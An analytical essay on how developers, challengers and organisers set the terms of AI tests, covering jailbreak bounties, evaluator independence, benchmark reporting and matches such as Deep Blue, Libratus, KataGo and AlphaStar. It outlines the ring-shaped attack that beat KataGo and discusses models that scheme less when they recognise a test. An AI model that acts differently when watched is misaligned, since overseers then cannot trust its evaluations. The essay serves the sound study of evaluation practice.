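# Who sets the rules when AI developers and outside challengers test AI systems

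## The parties, the terms of a test and the claims that rest on them

An adversarial test of an AI system sets the system, or the safeguards around it, against someone who is trying to beat it, break it or check it. Three parties take part. The *developer* is the company or team that built the system. The *challenger* is the person or group testing it, such as a chess player, a hacker looking for a flaw, or a research group measuring what a new model can do. The *organiser* runs the test and applies its rules. The organiser is sometimes a neutral body, such as a games federation or a government institute, and sometimes the developer, which then writes the rules, hosts the event and announces the outcome.

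Before such a test can start, somebody has to settle many practical matters, such as how long it lasts and who keeps the recordings. These decisions are the *test terms*, and the same system can win under one set of terms and lose under another.

### Three settings

In a *human-machine match*, a person or a team plays a game against a program, as the chess champion Garry Kasparov did against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The two sides accept the rules of the game but argue about the time limits, the rest days and whether the player may study the program's earlier games. The developer hopes the match will support a *capability claim*, a statement that the system can do something, such as beat a champion.

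A *bug bounty* is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for flaws that meet stated criteria. AI developers borrowed the idea from software security. Their bounties often pay for a *jailbreak*, a way of wording or disguising a request so that a model answers something its safeguards should block. If nobody collects the money, the developer can use that result to support a *safety claim*, a statement that the system will not do something harmful or that nobody can make it do so.

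The remaining setting is the *red-teaming or evaluation agreement*. A developer lets an outside organisation, a *third-party evaluator*, test a model or review the safety evidence for it, often before release. *Red-teaming* means trying to make the model fail or misbehave; other evaluations measure what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, sorted this work by purpose in a 2025 report. Outsiders may confirm the developer's assessment, for instance by re-running its tests. They may also probe the same safety conclusions with methods they choose themselves, or lend expertise that the developer's staff lack. Readers of a result should want to know which of these took place, because a re-run can expose a scoring error but still uses the questions the developer chose.

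The developer usually has more power in these agreements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that the leading companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays, what becomes public and how to read the results. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the issue. They trace the companies' control to a simple arrangement in which the company holds the model, the logs and the data, and evaluators come in by invitation or contract. This is true even of the "embedded" evaluators, with access like an employee's, whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to take in.

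*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design (who picks the tasks, the measures and the scoring) from authority over its infrastructure (who controls the computers, the data, the money and access to the model). In a 2025 joint exercise by government AI institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no documentation of them running the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led that work. In the paper's cases, control over design without control over infrastructure never brought more than partial independence. The cases are few, and none is a chess match or a bounty, but the distinction is still useful when a developer reports that outsiders designed a test, because the developer may have controlled the machines it ran on.

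### What the two sides agree

Suppose a lock maker invites a locksmith to try to open its new lock in public.

*Preparation* is what each side may study and change before the test. The locksmith might buy the lock and practise on it for a month, or first see it on the day. The maker might watch the practice and swap a part overnight. *Match conditions* are the time, tools and setting for the attempt. Allowing ten minutes with a hairpin tests the lock differently from allowing a weekend with a drill. For an AI model, the conditions include the *harness*, which is the software, tools and instructions around the model during a test.

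*Access* is how much of the system the challenger can examine and use, and for how long. A tester with *black-box* access to a language model can only type requests and read the answers, while one with *white-box* access can also inspect the model's internal workings.

The *success criterion* defines what counts as a win. In a lock-picking test, it would specify whether the lock must open once or three times in a row, and whether breaking it counts. Some AI bounties pay only for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions, and each bounty defines its own set. A method that works on half the questions may then earn nothing and have no effect on the result.

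*Records* are the film of the attempt or, in AI testing, mostly logs of inputs, outputs and actions. The term also covers who keeps them. *Publication* covers who may describe the outcome, and when. The maker has *editorial control* if it can edit the film before anyone else sees it.

*Permission* is the tester's legal basis for running the test. Someone who runs the same test without it looks a lot like an attacker. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue, ban or report people who test in good faith within stated limits. *Payment* may be a flat fee, a prize awarded only if the tester breaks the system, or nothing except publicity.

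Professional evaluators call part of this list a *protocol*. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a protocol as the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation: which questions to include, how to put them to the model and how to score the answers. NAAIMES is the network of government institutes that ran the exercise with Kenya, under an earlier name. Its guide also calls for evaluators to keep complete logs and record whether the model's safeguards were on or off. The terms of a test cover more than the protocol, because they also settle who may publish, who pays and who might end up in court.

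### From a result to a claim

Suppose one locksmith, with hand tools and no practice, fails to open a lock in thirty minutes. The advertisement will call the lock "unpickable", which is a broader claim than the test supports.

A test result describes what happened under particular terms, but announcements usually report what happened and leave out the terms. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this occurs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. It gathered 101,955 published benchmark results and checked them for the few basic settings needed to rerun each test, such as the permitted length of the model's answers. The results covered 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, and at least one setting was missing for 96.5% of those combinations. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairings of a model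 with a benchmark. For these pairings, the developers' entries contained on average 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries.

These figures may understate what developers disclose, because the collection draws on leaderboards and automatic conversion and could miss settings reported in an appendix. It also covers no matches or bounties. Even so, 16.6% is low, and the whole field seems to leave out the terms of its tests, developers most of all. Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Chance explains some of these differences, since the threshold does not allow for it, but readers cannot tell how much without the settings.

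*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies to AI a principle from educational testing, that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and never to the test by itself. So nobody can say whether a chess match was "valid" until someone states what it is supposed to show. In one of Reynolds's cases, companies sold legal-research software as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because of how they had built it. A later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

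Reynolds also draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations always fit more than one generalisation. If a program wins six games against a champion, the wins fit "it plays better than any human" and "it plays better than a human who has never seen its games" equally well. Six more wins under the same terms would not distinguish between the two, so someone has to change the terms to do so.

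The gap also appears outside games. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system behaves in practice; in one medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) traces such failures to people collecting accurate observations for one purpose and then using them as evidence for a different claim.

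A test result supports a claim about ordinary use only if the test was at least as demanding as the conditions the claim covers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) measures this as *T* − *D*, where *T* is the rate at which a model misbehaves in the test and *D* is the rate in ordinary use. If the differential is zero or more, the model misbehaves at least as often in the test as in use, so *T* is a safe upper limit for *D*. If it is negative, *T* is too low to serve as that limit. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the safety claim is that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in use. If other evidence indicates that test-like surroundings suppress scheming, with a differential of −20 percentage points, then *D* = 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

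Running a test more often does not reveal whether a model behaves differently in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average pooled over test-like and ordinary settings cannot show the difference in behaviour between them. A hypothetical model that always misbehaves in the test and never in use gets the same pooled score as one that misbehaves half the time in both. The paper is mainly about models that recognise when someone is testing them, but the arithmetic is the same if the difference is due to an unskilled attacker or a short deadline.

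What counts as a demanding test depends on the claim. For "it beats the best humans", the match has to give a strong human every fair chance. For "nobody can get past the safeguards", the attackers need at least the skill, tools and patience of the people the claim is about. For "this model cannot help anyone build a weapon", the testers have to try hard to get the model to succeed, because it can fail a task simply through bad instructions or missing tools. Getting the best performance a model is capable of is called *elicitation*. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for meeting the EU's AI Act, sets a minimum standard for elicitation. Developers who sign must match what the relevant misusers could get out of the model, and must also match the tools and software people are likely to use with it.

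A test of typical performance, however, should resemble ordinary use, and making it harsher would also mislead. Some findings depend very little on who wrote the rules. If a challenger gets a model to do something once, that shows the model can do it under those conditions, but not how often it would do so in use.

Sound results can lead to an unsupported claim when someone combines them. A bounty might show that a model resists attack, and a hospital might show that its doctors catch most of the errors in a product built on that model. If the product runs a later version of the model, or the doctors saw only ordinary errors and no deliberate attacks, the two findings together do not show that the product is safe. Reynolds gives the general rule that warrant for each of two inferences does not give warrant for the chain. Kalkar and colleagues propose tying each finding to an "evaluation boundary",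 a written statement of which version, uses, users and controls the evaluators examined and what they left out.

### What each side stands to gain

The developer's interest changes direction with the kind of test.

| Kind of test | Outcome that suits the developer | Terms that would make it likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability contest | The machine wins | An opponent who has had little chance to study it |
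| Safeguard test | The attacker fails | Brief access, a narrow definition of a break |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Possibly a low score | Weak elicitation: few attempts, poor tools |

A developer may want a low score on the tests in the table's bottom row, although companies normally like high scores. Under the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer whose model crosses a threshold for dangerous capability has to add safeguards and then assess whether they work. A score just under the threshold avoids that work. Under the European Commission's code, a low score can also help a developer skip independent outside evaluation, if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. But the exemption also requires that the model score no higher on general capability, give or take a negligible margin, and that there be no other reason for concern.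 A company launching its most capable model yet will seldom qualify. The table entry is "possibly" because a skill like finding flaws in software is dangerous but also helps sell the model, so a developer may want a high score instead. Many people with a motive to behave badly don't, so an interest in a low score doesn't show that a developer will seek one.

Challengers have motives of their own. A bounty hunter earns more if the organiser accepts a small trick as a serious flaw. A champion has a reputation to defend, and a red-teamer builds one by breaking a well-known system. Some challengers work for a rival company. Others have strong views on the risks of AI and may find an ambiguous transcript more alarming than a colleague would.

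Evaluators can lean towards the developer as well. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work on researchers who depend on industry resources and so feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and company staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. They ask for neutrality, meaning that nobody starts with a preferred finding. They compare the problem with forensic science, which had to build safeguards against bias because expertise and good intentions were not enough to prevent it.

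## Preparation and game logs: what each side may study, change and inspect

A chess champion prepares to face another champion by replaying the opponent's old games and practising with people who can imitate the opponent's style. Preparing for a match against a program involves studying how it has played before, practising against it, and changing one's own side once the event has begun. The terms of a match can allow any one of these without the others, and can allow it for one side only. During the event, a human can pick a different opening after a bad day, while a developer may be able to replace the software.

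If the developer gives up that freedom, the program is a *frozen system*, a version that nobody may change after a stated date. The challenger then faces the same version they studied beforehand. Freezing can also be partial. For example, a chess company might freeze the engine, which calculates the moves, but still edit the *opening book*, a stored list of early moves that the program plays without calculating them.

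### Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997

IBM's Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, in a six-game match sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), according to *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, an eyewitness report. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first win by a computer over a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied how it had played, found weaknesses, and won three of the remaining five games and drew two. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer-chess researchers Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), reports a consensus that Kasparov was getting stronger as the match went on and would have pulled further ahead in a longer one.

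IBM published a summary of the contract for the audience, titled *Rules* (1996). It allowed IBM to replace any or all of the hardware and software at any time during play, but work in the playing hall could take place only on Deep Blue's turn. Deep Blue's operator had to give the arbiter a printout within an hour of each game.

The rematch took place in Manhattan in May 1997. IBM spent about $5 million staging it, Business Standard reported, and put up a $1.1 million prize. Yergin (2005) reposted the playing rules on a chess forum in *A Blast from the past*. IBM could again replace hardware or software at any time, although Kasparov now gained five minutes on the clock if anyone had to make repairs in the hall. The reposted rules do not mention printouts, though the contract may have.

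In his *Time* article *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* (1997), Kasparov later complained that IBM had been "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor". "Arbitrator" overstates IBM's role, because under the rules the ACM appointed the arbiter, who had to be acceptable to both Kasparov and IBM, and an appeals board agreeable to both sides could overrule the arbiter. But Schaeffer and Plaat acknowledge that IBM funded every neutral person at the match. They do not question anyone's integrity, and they add that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

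IBM's team knew far more about Kasparov's play than he knew about the new machine's. The team could study his whole published career, while he had only the six games an older machine had played in Philadelphia and the exhibition games of Deep Blue Junior, a smaller version that toured the country. *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, a forum post by sje, says that IBM released no games played by the new hardware and rates this as the term that hurt Kasparov most. Before the match, outsiders knew only that IBM had remade the chess chip and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work on the program full-time.

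Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chip, described Benjamin's work in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). Benjamin played the machine every day, taking moves back and trying again until he found something it handled badly. The engineers then changed the program or the chip. Benjamin once showed them that it can help to line up rooks on a closed file (a column blocked by pawns) and wait for the best moment to open it. Hsu wired a bonus for this into the hardware. Deep Blue did this in game two of the match, and Kasparov spent the game defending.

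IBM had a grandmaster practise against the new machine for months, while Kasparov first played it in game one. Kasparov wrote that he had followed the conventional wisdom about playing computers, which was to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes. This worked once, but Schaeffer and Plaat blame him for preparing this way, saying he refused to believe Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs. The criticism seems fair, but he also had no games by the new machine that might have changed his mind.

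The last game is the best evidence that this mattered. With the score at 2½ each, Kasparov advanced a pawn on his seventh move, which allowed Deep Blue to give up a knight for an attack on his king. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes Kasparov as later saying that he knew the sacrifice was strong but expected a computer to decline it.

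Hsu's account makes this believable. Chess programs of the time did badly in that position because they won back a pawn and let their attack fade. Shortly before the match, someone had published an account of beating a computer from the same position. But Deep Blue's team and their grandmaster had looked at it about two months earlier. The team had also raised the weight the program gave to king safety, so it scored itself ahead despite the lost knight and kept attacking. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. Hsu thought that even the 1996 version of Deep Blue would have lost from that position.

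If Hsu and Kasparov are right, Kasparov lost the deciding game by betting that Deep Blue would behave like other programs. A few practice games against the new version might have warned him, and a draw in that game would have tied the match 3–3. Practice might also have made no difference, since he kept choosing openings he rarely played and, in game two, resigned a position he could have drawn.

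In 1997, Kasparov could not even rely on weaknesses he found during the match, because they might be gone by a later game. He wrote that IBM's team said it had software for changing the program's style from game to game, and that he faced "a very flexible, quickly changing opponent". In 1996, he had spotted weaknesses and exploited them for the rest of the match.

### The request for the logs

Game two also started the argument over records. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material immediately and played a quiet bishop move that Kasparov thought only the best humans could find. Later it blundered and allowed a *perpetual check*, an endless series of attacks on the king that forces a draw. Kasparov assumed Deep Blue would not have allowed a draw, so he resigned. His team told him the next day that he could have forced one. He could not understand how one program had made both moves, and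 after game three he suggested in public that human players might have been helping it.

Schaeffer and Plaat gave an ordinary explanation for the move. The program normally took about three minutes per move, but it spent roughly fifteen on this one because its original choice, a queen move, had begun to look worse as the search went deeper. It kept searching and found the bishop move, but the perpetual check was slightly too deep for it to find. A log of the game could have confirmed nearly all of this, since such logs record how long and how deep the program searched and which moves it preferred along the way.

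Kasparov asked for the printouts, but two weeks after the match he wrote that he still had not received the complete set. IBM later put the logs of all six games on its research website, and *Deep Blue Establishes Historic Landmark* (Newborn, 2011) lists where to find them. The file names all contain the word "clean", which may mean only that somebody tidied the formatting. Experts can check whether the recorded searches look like they came from the same program. But IBM held the files throughout, so a determined sceptic could still say that IBM had edited them. The logs would have been much harder to dismiss if the arbiter had received a copy an hour after game two.

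IBM did have a competitive reason to refuse. A log shows the program's evaluation of a position and the reply it predicts, which would help an opponent with four games left to play. The rules for Kasparov's 2003 match against another program, Deep Junior, avoided this problem. According to ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003), the operator had to give the arbiter the log after each game, preferably within half an hour, along with a copy of the program used. The arbiter then passed the log to a committee of experts acceptable to both sides, and everyone had to keep it confidential. This let the officials recreate a suspicious move without revealing anything about the program to Kasparov.

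Nobody has produced evidence that a human chose Deep Blue's moves, and Schaeffer and Plaat call the accusation unsubstantiated. According to *Deep Blue Chess Game*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, Kasparov said in a December 2016 podcast that he had changed his conclusions after reviewing the games with modern computers. "I am not writing any love letters to IBM," he said, but his respect for the Deep Blue team had gone up.

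### The rematch that nobody played

In his *Time* article, Kasparov challenged IBM to ten games over twenty days, with an independent organiser. Before the match, he also wanted to see the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral player or another computer while his representative was in the room.

IBM had little reason to accept a rematch. It valued the free publicity from the match at $500 million, and another match could only reduce that value. By October it had turned Kasparov down and retired the machine. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) quotes a spokesperson who told the press, "We've climbed Mount Everest."

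Kasparov also seems to have turned down a rematch. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* reports that Hsu later said he had the rights to build a bigger machine from the Deep Blue design, independently of IBM, and that Kasparov refused to play it. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000) reports an open letter in which Hsu made much the same complaint. Deep Blue never competed again, so no one found out how it would have done against a player who had studied it.

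*Deep Blue*, the IBM team's own paper (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), opens with the modest and accurate claim that the machine defeated the reigning champion in a six-game match in 1997. Newborn writes that the win entitled Deep Blue to be called the world's best chess player, then asks whether that claim was legitimate. Schaeffer and Plaat thought it was not yet legitimate, because in their view Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his chances. They also thought that other grandmasters with different styles, such as Anatoly Karpov, might have given the machine trouble.

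### Kramnik and the frozen program

Vladimir Kramnik took Kasparov's title in 2000 and twice played Deep Fritz, a commercial program from the German company ChessBase. The organisers of the match in Bahrain were mindful of the 1997 match. Raymond Keene, the match director, promised in *Brains in Bahrain* (Keene, 2001) that this time the playing field would be level.

*BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions* (Laight, 2001) reposts an exchange in which the organisers explained their rules in answer to a list of hostile questions. That August they had sent a copy of the program to Kramnik's assistant, Miguel Illescas, who had helped IBM test Deep Blue four years earlier. The final version was to follow. The program would have to answer the arbiter's test positions as it had before the match, to show that nobody had changed the engine. Between games ChessBase could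 make the program prefer different openings from its existing book, and could add at most ten *ply* of new moves (five moves by each side).

Kasparov's website complained that the terms were too generous to the human player, Kramnik. It asked what would stop him from finding hundreds of games in which he beat the program and then repeating eight of them for a million dollars. The organisers answered that the program could vary its openings, so a rehearsed win might work once.

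The attacks of September 11 delayed the match until October 2002. In *Thirty years happy birthday Fritz 6*, Frederic Friedel (2021), who co-founded ChessBase and was on the program's side, recalls that Kramnik spent a week practising against the program in Germany. The practice seems to have helped, because Kramnik led 3–1 after four games. In *20 years ago*, Kohlmeyer (2022) reports that Frans Morsch, one of the program's developers, complained that every game so far had reached the kind of position Kramnik wanted.

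Then Kramnik lost two games in a row, one through a blunder and the other after a risky sacrifice, and the match finished 4–4. Kohlmeyer attributes the turnaround to the champion's tiredness and to better programming after the rest days, when the early exchanges of queens stopped. The better programming need not have breached the freeze. The Chess Programming Wiki says that ChessBase had to freeze the code several months ahead and could change only the program's opening preferences, but steering it towards other openings would be enough to keep the queens on the board. Even a small freedom to adjust a program can make much of what an opponent has learned about it useless.

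The terms for their second match, in Bonn in 2006, were the most generous. ChessPro's *Match Rules* gives them in full. Kramnik and the arbiter received the final version by 1 October, eight weeks before the first game. After that ChessBase could only fix bugs, and it had to notify both in writing and show the effect of each change on a test position. The definition of a bug was a little loose, since it included "obvious positional errors". During the match Kramnik's team could copy the engine straight from the tournament machine, with the arbiter watching. The arbiter personally entered any changes to the opening book and tried to reproduce each opening afterwards on a separate computer. After every game the arbiter and Kramnik's team received the printout Kasparov had wanted, which showed the program's evaluation, search depth, expected move and thinking time.

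Kramnik could watch the program's opening book on a screen while the program was still playing moves from that book. ChessBase called this a "special concession" in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*.

Kramnik lost 4–2. In one of his two defeats he overlooked a checkmate in one move, which no amount of preparation would have prevented.

| Match | What the human could study beforehand | What the developer could change between games | Result |
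|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | No games by the new version | Anything | Machine won 3½–2½ |
| Deep Fritz, 2002 | The program itself | Opening book, within limits | 4–4 |
| Deep Junior, 2003 | A copy that could be six months old | Anything | 3–3 |
| Deep Fritz, 2006 | The final version, for eight weeks | Opening book within limits, and bug fixes | Machine won 4–2 |

The table cannot show how much preparation helped, because the programs and hardware improved from year to year, the players differed, and six or eight games is a tiny sample. Even so, I think Deep Fritz's win in 2006 is better evidence of superiority over humans than Deep Blue's more famous one. When readers of Chess Daily News (2006) saw the Bonn rules, several complained that the organisers had rigged them in Kramnik's favour. One pointed out that if he still could not win with all these advantages, it was hard to see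 who could, and I think that reader was right.

### When both sides can adapt

Another way to make preparation fair is to let both sides change during the match. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2017) describes a January 2017 match between four professionals and Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. Over twenty days, they played 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bets.

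In the evenings the professionals compared notes on Libratus's weaknesses. Its stored strategy covered only some of the possible bet sizes, and the professionals looked for sizes it handled poorly. Each night, a part of the program called the self-improver identified the gaps their bets had exposed and used a supercomputer to compute better responses. It did not model the players' mistakes.

In poker, unlike chess, a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one for a long time. The organisers therefore divided the professionals into pairs and played every set of cards twice, so that Libratus got the same cards in one room as the human got in the other. They also removed some of the luck from *all-in* hands, in which a player has bet everything and only the remaining cards decide the outcome. For these hands, they paid the average over all the cards that could have come.

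Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands, or about 14.7 chips a hand. That is about 0.147 of the *big blind*, a compulsory bet of 100 chips. With most of the luck removed, a lead this large over that many hands is very unlikely to be chance.

This is much stronger evidence than six games of chess, and the professionals had twenty days to learn. But a supercomputer repaired Libratus every night, so a weakness they found one day might be gone the next. The match showed that Libratus could stay ahead of four experts with these repairs, but not how an unchanging copy would do against people who could study it for a year.

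### Unlimited practice against a fixed Go program

Researchers have since run almost exactly that experiment in the board game Go, using KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human under normal conditions. Anyone can download a version and keep it, so challengers can get a frozen system without negotiating a contract.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues took advantage of this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Go programs usually learn by playing copies of themselves, but Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it only for winning. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could get the network's output for any position but had no access to the network's internal workings. Training the adversary took at most 14% of the computing used to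 train KataGo.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo superhuman, yet it plays Go so badly that ordinary amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by letting it build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo rates the group as safe until it is too late to save it.

People can also learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo-based bot on a public server.

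KataGo is superhuman against people who play good Go, but it can lose to an amateur who has practised on a fixed copy of it or read about someone else's practice. If the world's best Go player had lost six games out of six to KataGo before anyone knew about this weakness, the result would have been genuine, but a headline that no human can beat KataGo would have been false.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested whether a developer can fix a problem once somebody has found it. They looked at three defences. The first was training that KataGo's developers had already given it on hand-made positions containing the ring trick. For the second, the researchers tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and for the third, they built a Go program around a different type of neural network. Some of the defences worked well against the old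 adversaries, but the researchers then froze each defended program and trained a new adversary against it. In the main tests, these new adversaries won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively, mostly with variations on the ring trick.

A test may mislead if the developer can patch the system between rounds but the challenger cannot resume practice. The patched program may beat the earlier attack and appear fixed while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Tseng and colleagues discovered this only because they could start practising again from scratch.

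None of this proves that Deep Blue had the same kind of weakness, and nobody outside IBM ever had the chance to look for one. Deep Blue worked quite differently from KataGo, relying on a huge search and on rules that people had written and tuned.

### "He signed the contract"

An obvious objection to Kasparov's complaint is that he knew the terms and took the money. He had played IBM before and had advisers. He said, "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions." Sports Illustrated's *Tangled Up in Blue* (1997) reports that at the press conference after the match he called accepting them his biggest mistake.

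For this reason, I would say that IBM did not cheat him out of anything he was owed, but that has no bearing on what the match showed about chess. If two grandmasters freely agreed to play for the world title with one minute each on the clock, the winner would be entitled to the prize, but the result would not prove that the winner was the better player at normal speed.

Human champions also work on new openings in secret for months and would refuse to share their notes. But in any other high-level match, as sje points out, each player can look up hundreds or thousands of the other's games. A challenger for the world title normally has to get through qualifying matches first, and those games are public. IBM skipped this stage. Schaeffer and Plaat write that IBM "bought the right to play Kasparov; they did not earn it." A human player's way of judging positions also cannot change overnight.

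The objection is stronger against Kramnik's terms. No human champion has ever had to give an opponent a perfect copy of themselves to practise on, and if Kramnik had won in Bonn, ChessBase could reasonably have said that he had beaten a fixed program he had been able to practise against. A public record of recent games and a limit on changes during the match would be enough to support a claim such as "this program would do well among the world's top players". The much stronger claim that no human can beat the program requires a frozen copy and plenty of time for people to look for ways to beat it.

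IBM could not have sent Kasparov a copy of Deep Blue, because it ran on a large computer with hundreds of custom chips. ChessBase, by contrast, was already selling its program to the public. But IBM could have let Kasparov see some games. Providing the ten logged games he asked for after the match would have taken a few days of machine time and given away part of IBM's surprise.

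## Match conditions: speed, interface, tools and scoring

However well the two sides have prepared, the organiser still has to decide what each may see, do and consult during the test. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a person placed its stones on the board. Nobody thought this unfair, because handling the stones is not part of being good at Go. In a fast video game, though, handling the controls is a large part of being good. The rules on what each side may consult matter too, because a doctor faced with a rare disease would normally look things up.

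*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists what an organiser could try to equalise. The list includes what each side sees, which actions it can take and how quickly it reacts. It also covers hours of practice, compiled knowledge such as a chess opening book, and computing power. Humans get tired and nervous, which favours the machine, but they also start with general knowledge, such as that coins are good and fire is bad, which gave them an advantage in 2019.

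"Leveling the Playing Field" concludes that a match between a human and a machine can be completely fair only if the machine is practically a human being, because there is no natural place to stop correcting for differences between them. If a program reads the positions of objects straight from the game, the organiser can make it read the screen instead, and then make it press real keys with a robot arm, but by then the match is mostly testing robotics. Helping the human eventually becomes just as silly, since a player with enough computer assistance is a second copy of the program.

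To test most claims, the two sides need to be equal only in whatever the claim is not about. If a developer says its program is a better strategist than a professional, it has to remove the program's advantage in clicking speed. If it says the program could manage a fast industrial process, speed is a real strength, and limiting it would hide something useful. No setting is neutral, because every limit determines which skill the match measures, and the developer usually sets the limits.

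### AlphaStar's camera and clicking speed

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, all in real time. The screen shows only part of the map, so a player has to keep moving the view, or camera. Professionals perform hundreds of actions a minute.

DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reported ten wins in ten games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It described the games as being "under professional match conditions" and without any game restrictions. The games used one map and one of the three races, Protoss, which is not the race TLO plays professionally.

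AlphaStar also didn't have to move a camera. It received a list of every visible unit on the map, as if the view were zoomed all the way out. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, told players on Reddit that the team had relaxed the camera restriction mostly for computational reasons. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who follows StarCraft, describes a game in which MaNa sent in Dark Templars, units that a human sees only as a faint shimmer on the screen. AlphaStar began building the counter to them as soon as they came within range.

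The other complaint was about speed. AlphaStar averaged fewer actions a minute than MaNa, about 280 to his 390, but viewers counted bursts of 900 and even 1,500 a minute during fights. According to Irpan, DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at a rate of 600 a minute over any five seconds, with lower caps over longer periods. That cap allows 50 actions in five seconds, and a program that takes all 50 in the first two seconds is acting at 1,500 a minute. AlphaStar could therefore stay within the cap and still do things no human can do. It won one game by massing Stalkers, a basic unit that can teleport short distances, and moving them in and out of danger so precisely that they destroyed the units that normally beat them.

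Irpan thinks viewers were angry because DeepMind had broken an implicit contract. DeepMind's statements about AlphaStar's average speed were all true, but they led people to expect a program that played like a very good human. He also reasonably defends AlphaStar by pointing out that older programs took thousands of actions a minute and still lost to professionals, because speed was not enough without judgement about when to fight.

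DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game. In a forum thread, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), one reader objected that the title should have split the score into 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it. Splitting the score is more honest, but one game can't show that the camera caused the loss, especially since the new version had trained for only seven days and MaNa had already played five games against other versions of AlphaStar.

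DeepMind's own inference was no stronger. On its internal leaderboard, the version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera ranked almost level with one that saw the whole map at once. The company concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions rather than clicking speed, reactions or the interface. But the leaderboard ranked AlphaStar agents only against each other. The comparison also varied only the interface, so it could not rule out clicking speed as a reason for the wins.

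The later study in *Nature*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, changed most of the terms.

| | Matches of December 2018 | Online games of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Everything in sight, anywhere on the map | A movable camera |
| Cap over five seconds | 50 actions | 22 actions |
| Races and maps | One race, one map | Three races, four maps |
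| Opponents | Two professionals | Whoever the online matchmaking system chose |
| Result | 10–0 | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

Even the caps are hard to compare. DeepMind's October post, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that one of the 22 actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter, so 22 may appear there as 66. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no notion of fairness in such matches is universally accepted. They worked out the conditions with professional players and the game's publisher, and TLO, a professional who had joined the team and is a co-author of the paper, approved the result. He had lost to the old version, so he was well placed to judge, but he was no longer an outsider when he wrote that the new one "feels very fair".

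The *Nature* study contains a cleaner test of the camera than MaNa's game. Against the game's toughest standard built-in opponent, a version of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate human players won 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it. Loosening the cap on actions made agents slightly worse in training experiments, perhaps because they improved at fighting but neglected strategy. These agents were playing other programs, so the finding doesn't show how much the bursts had helped against MaNa.

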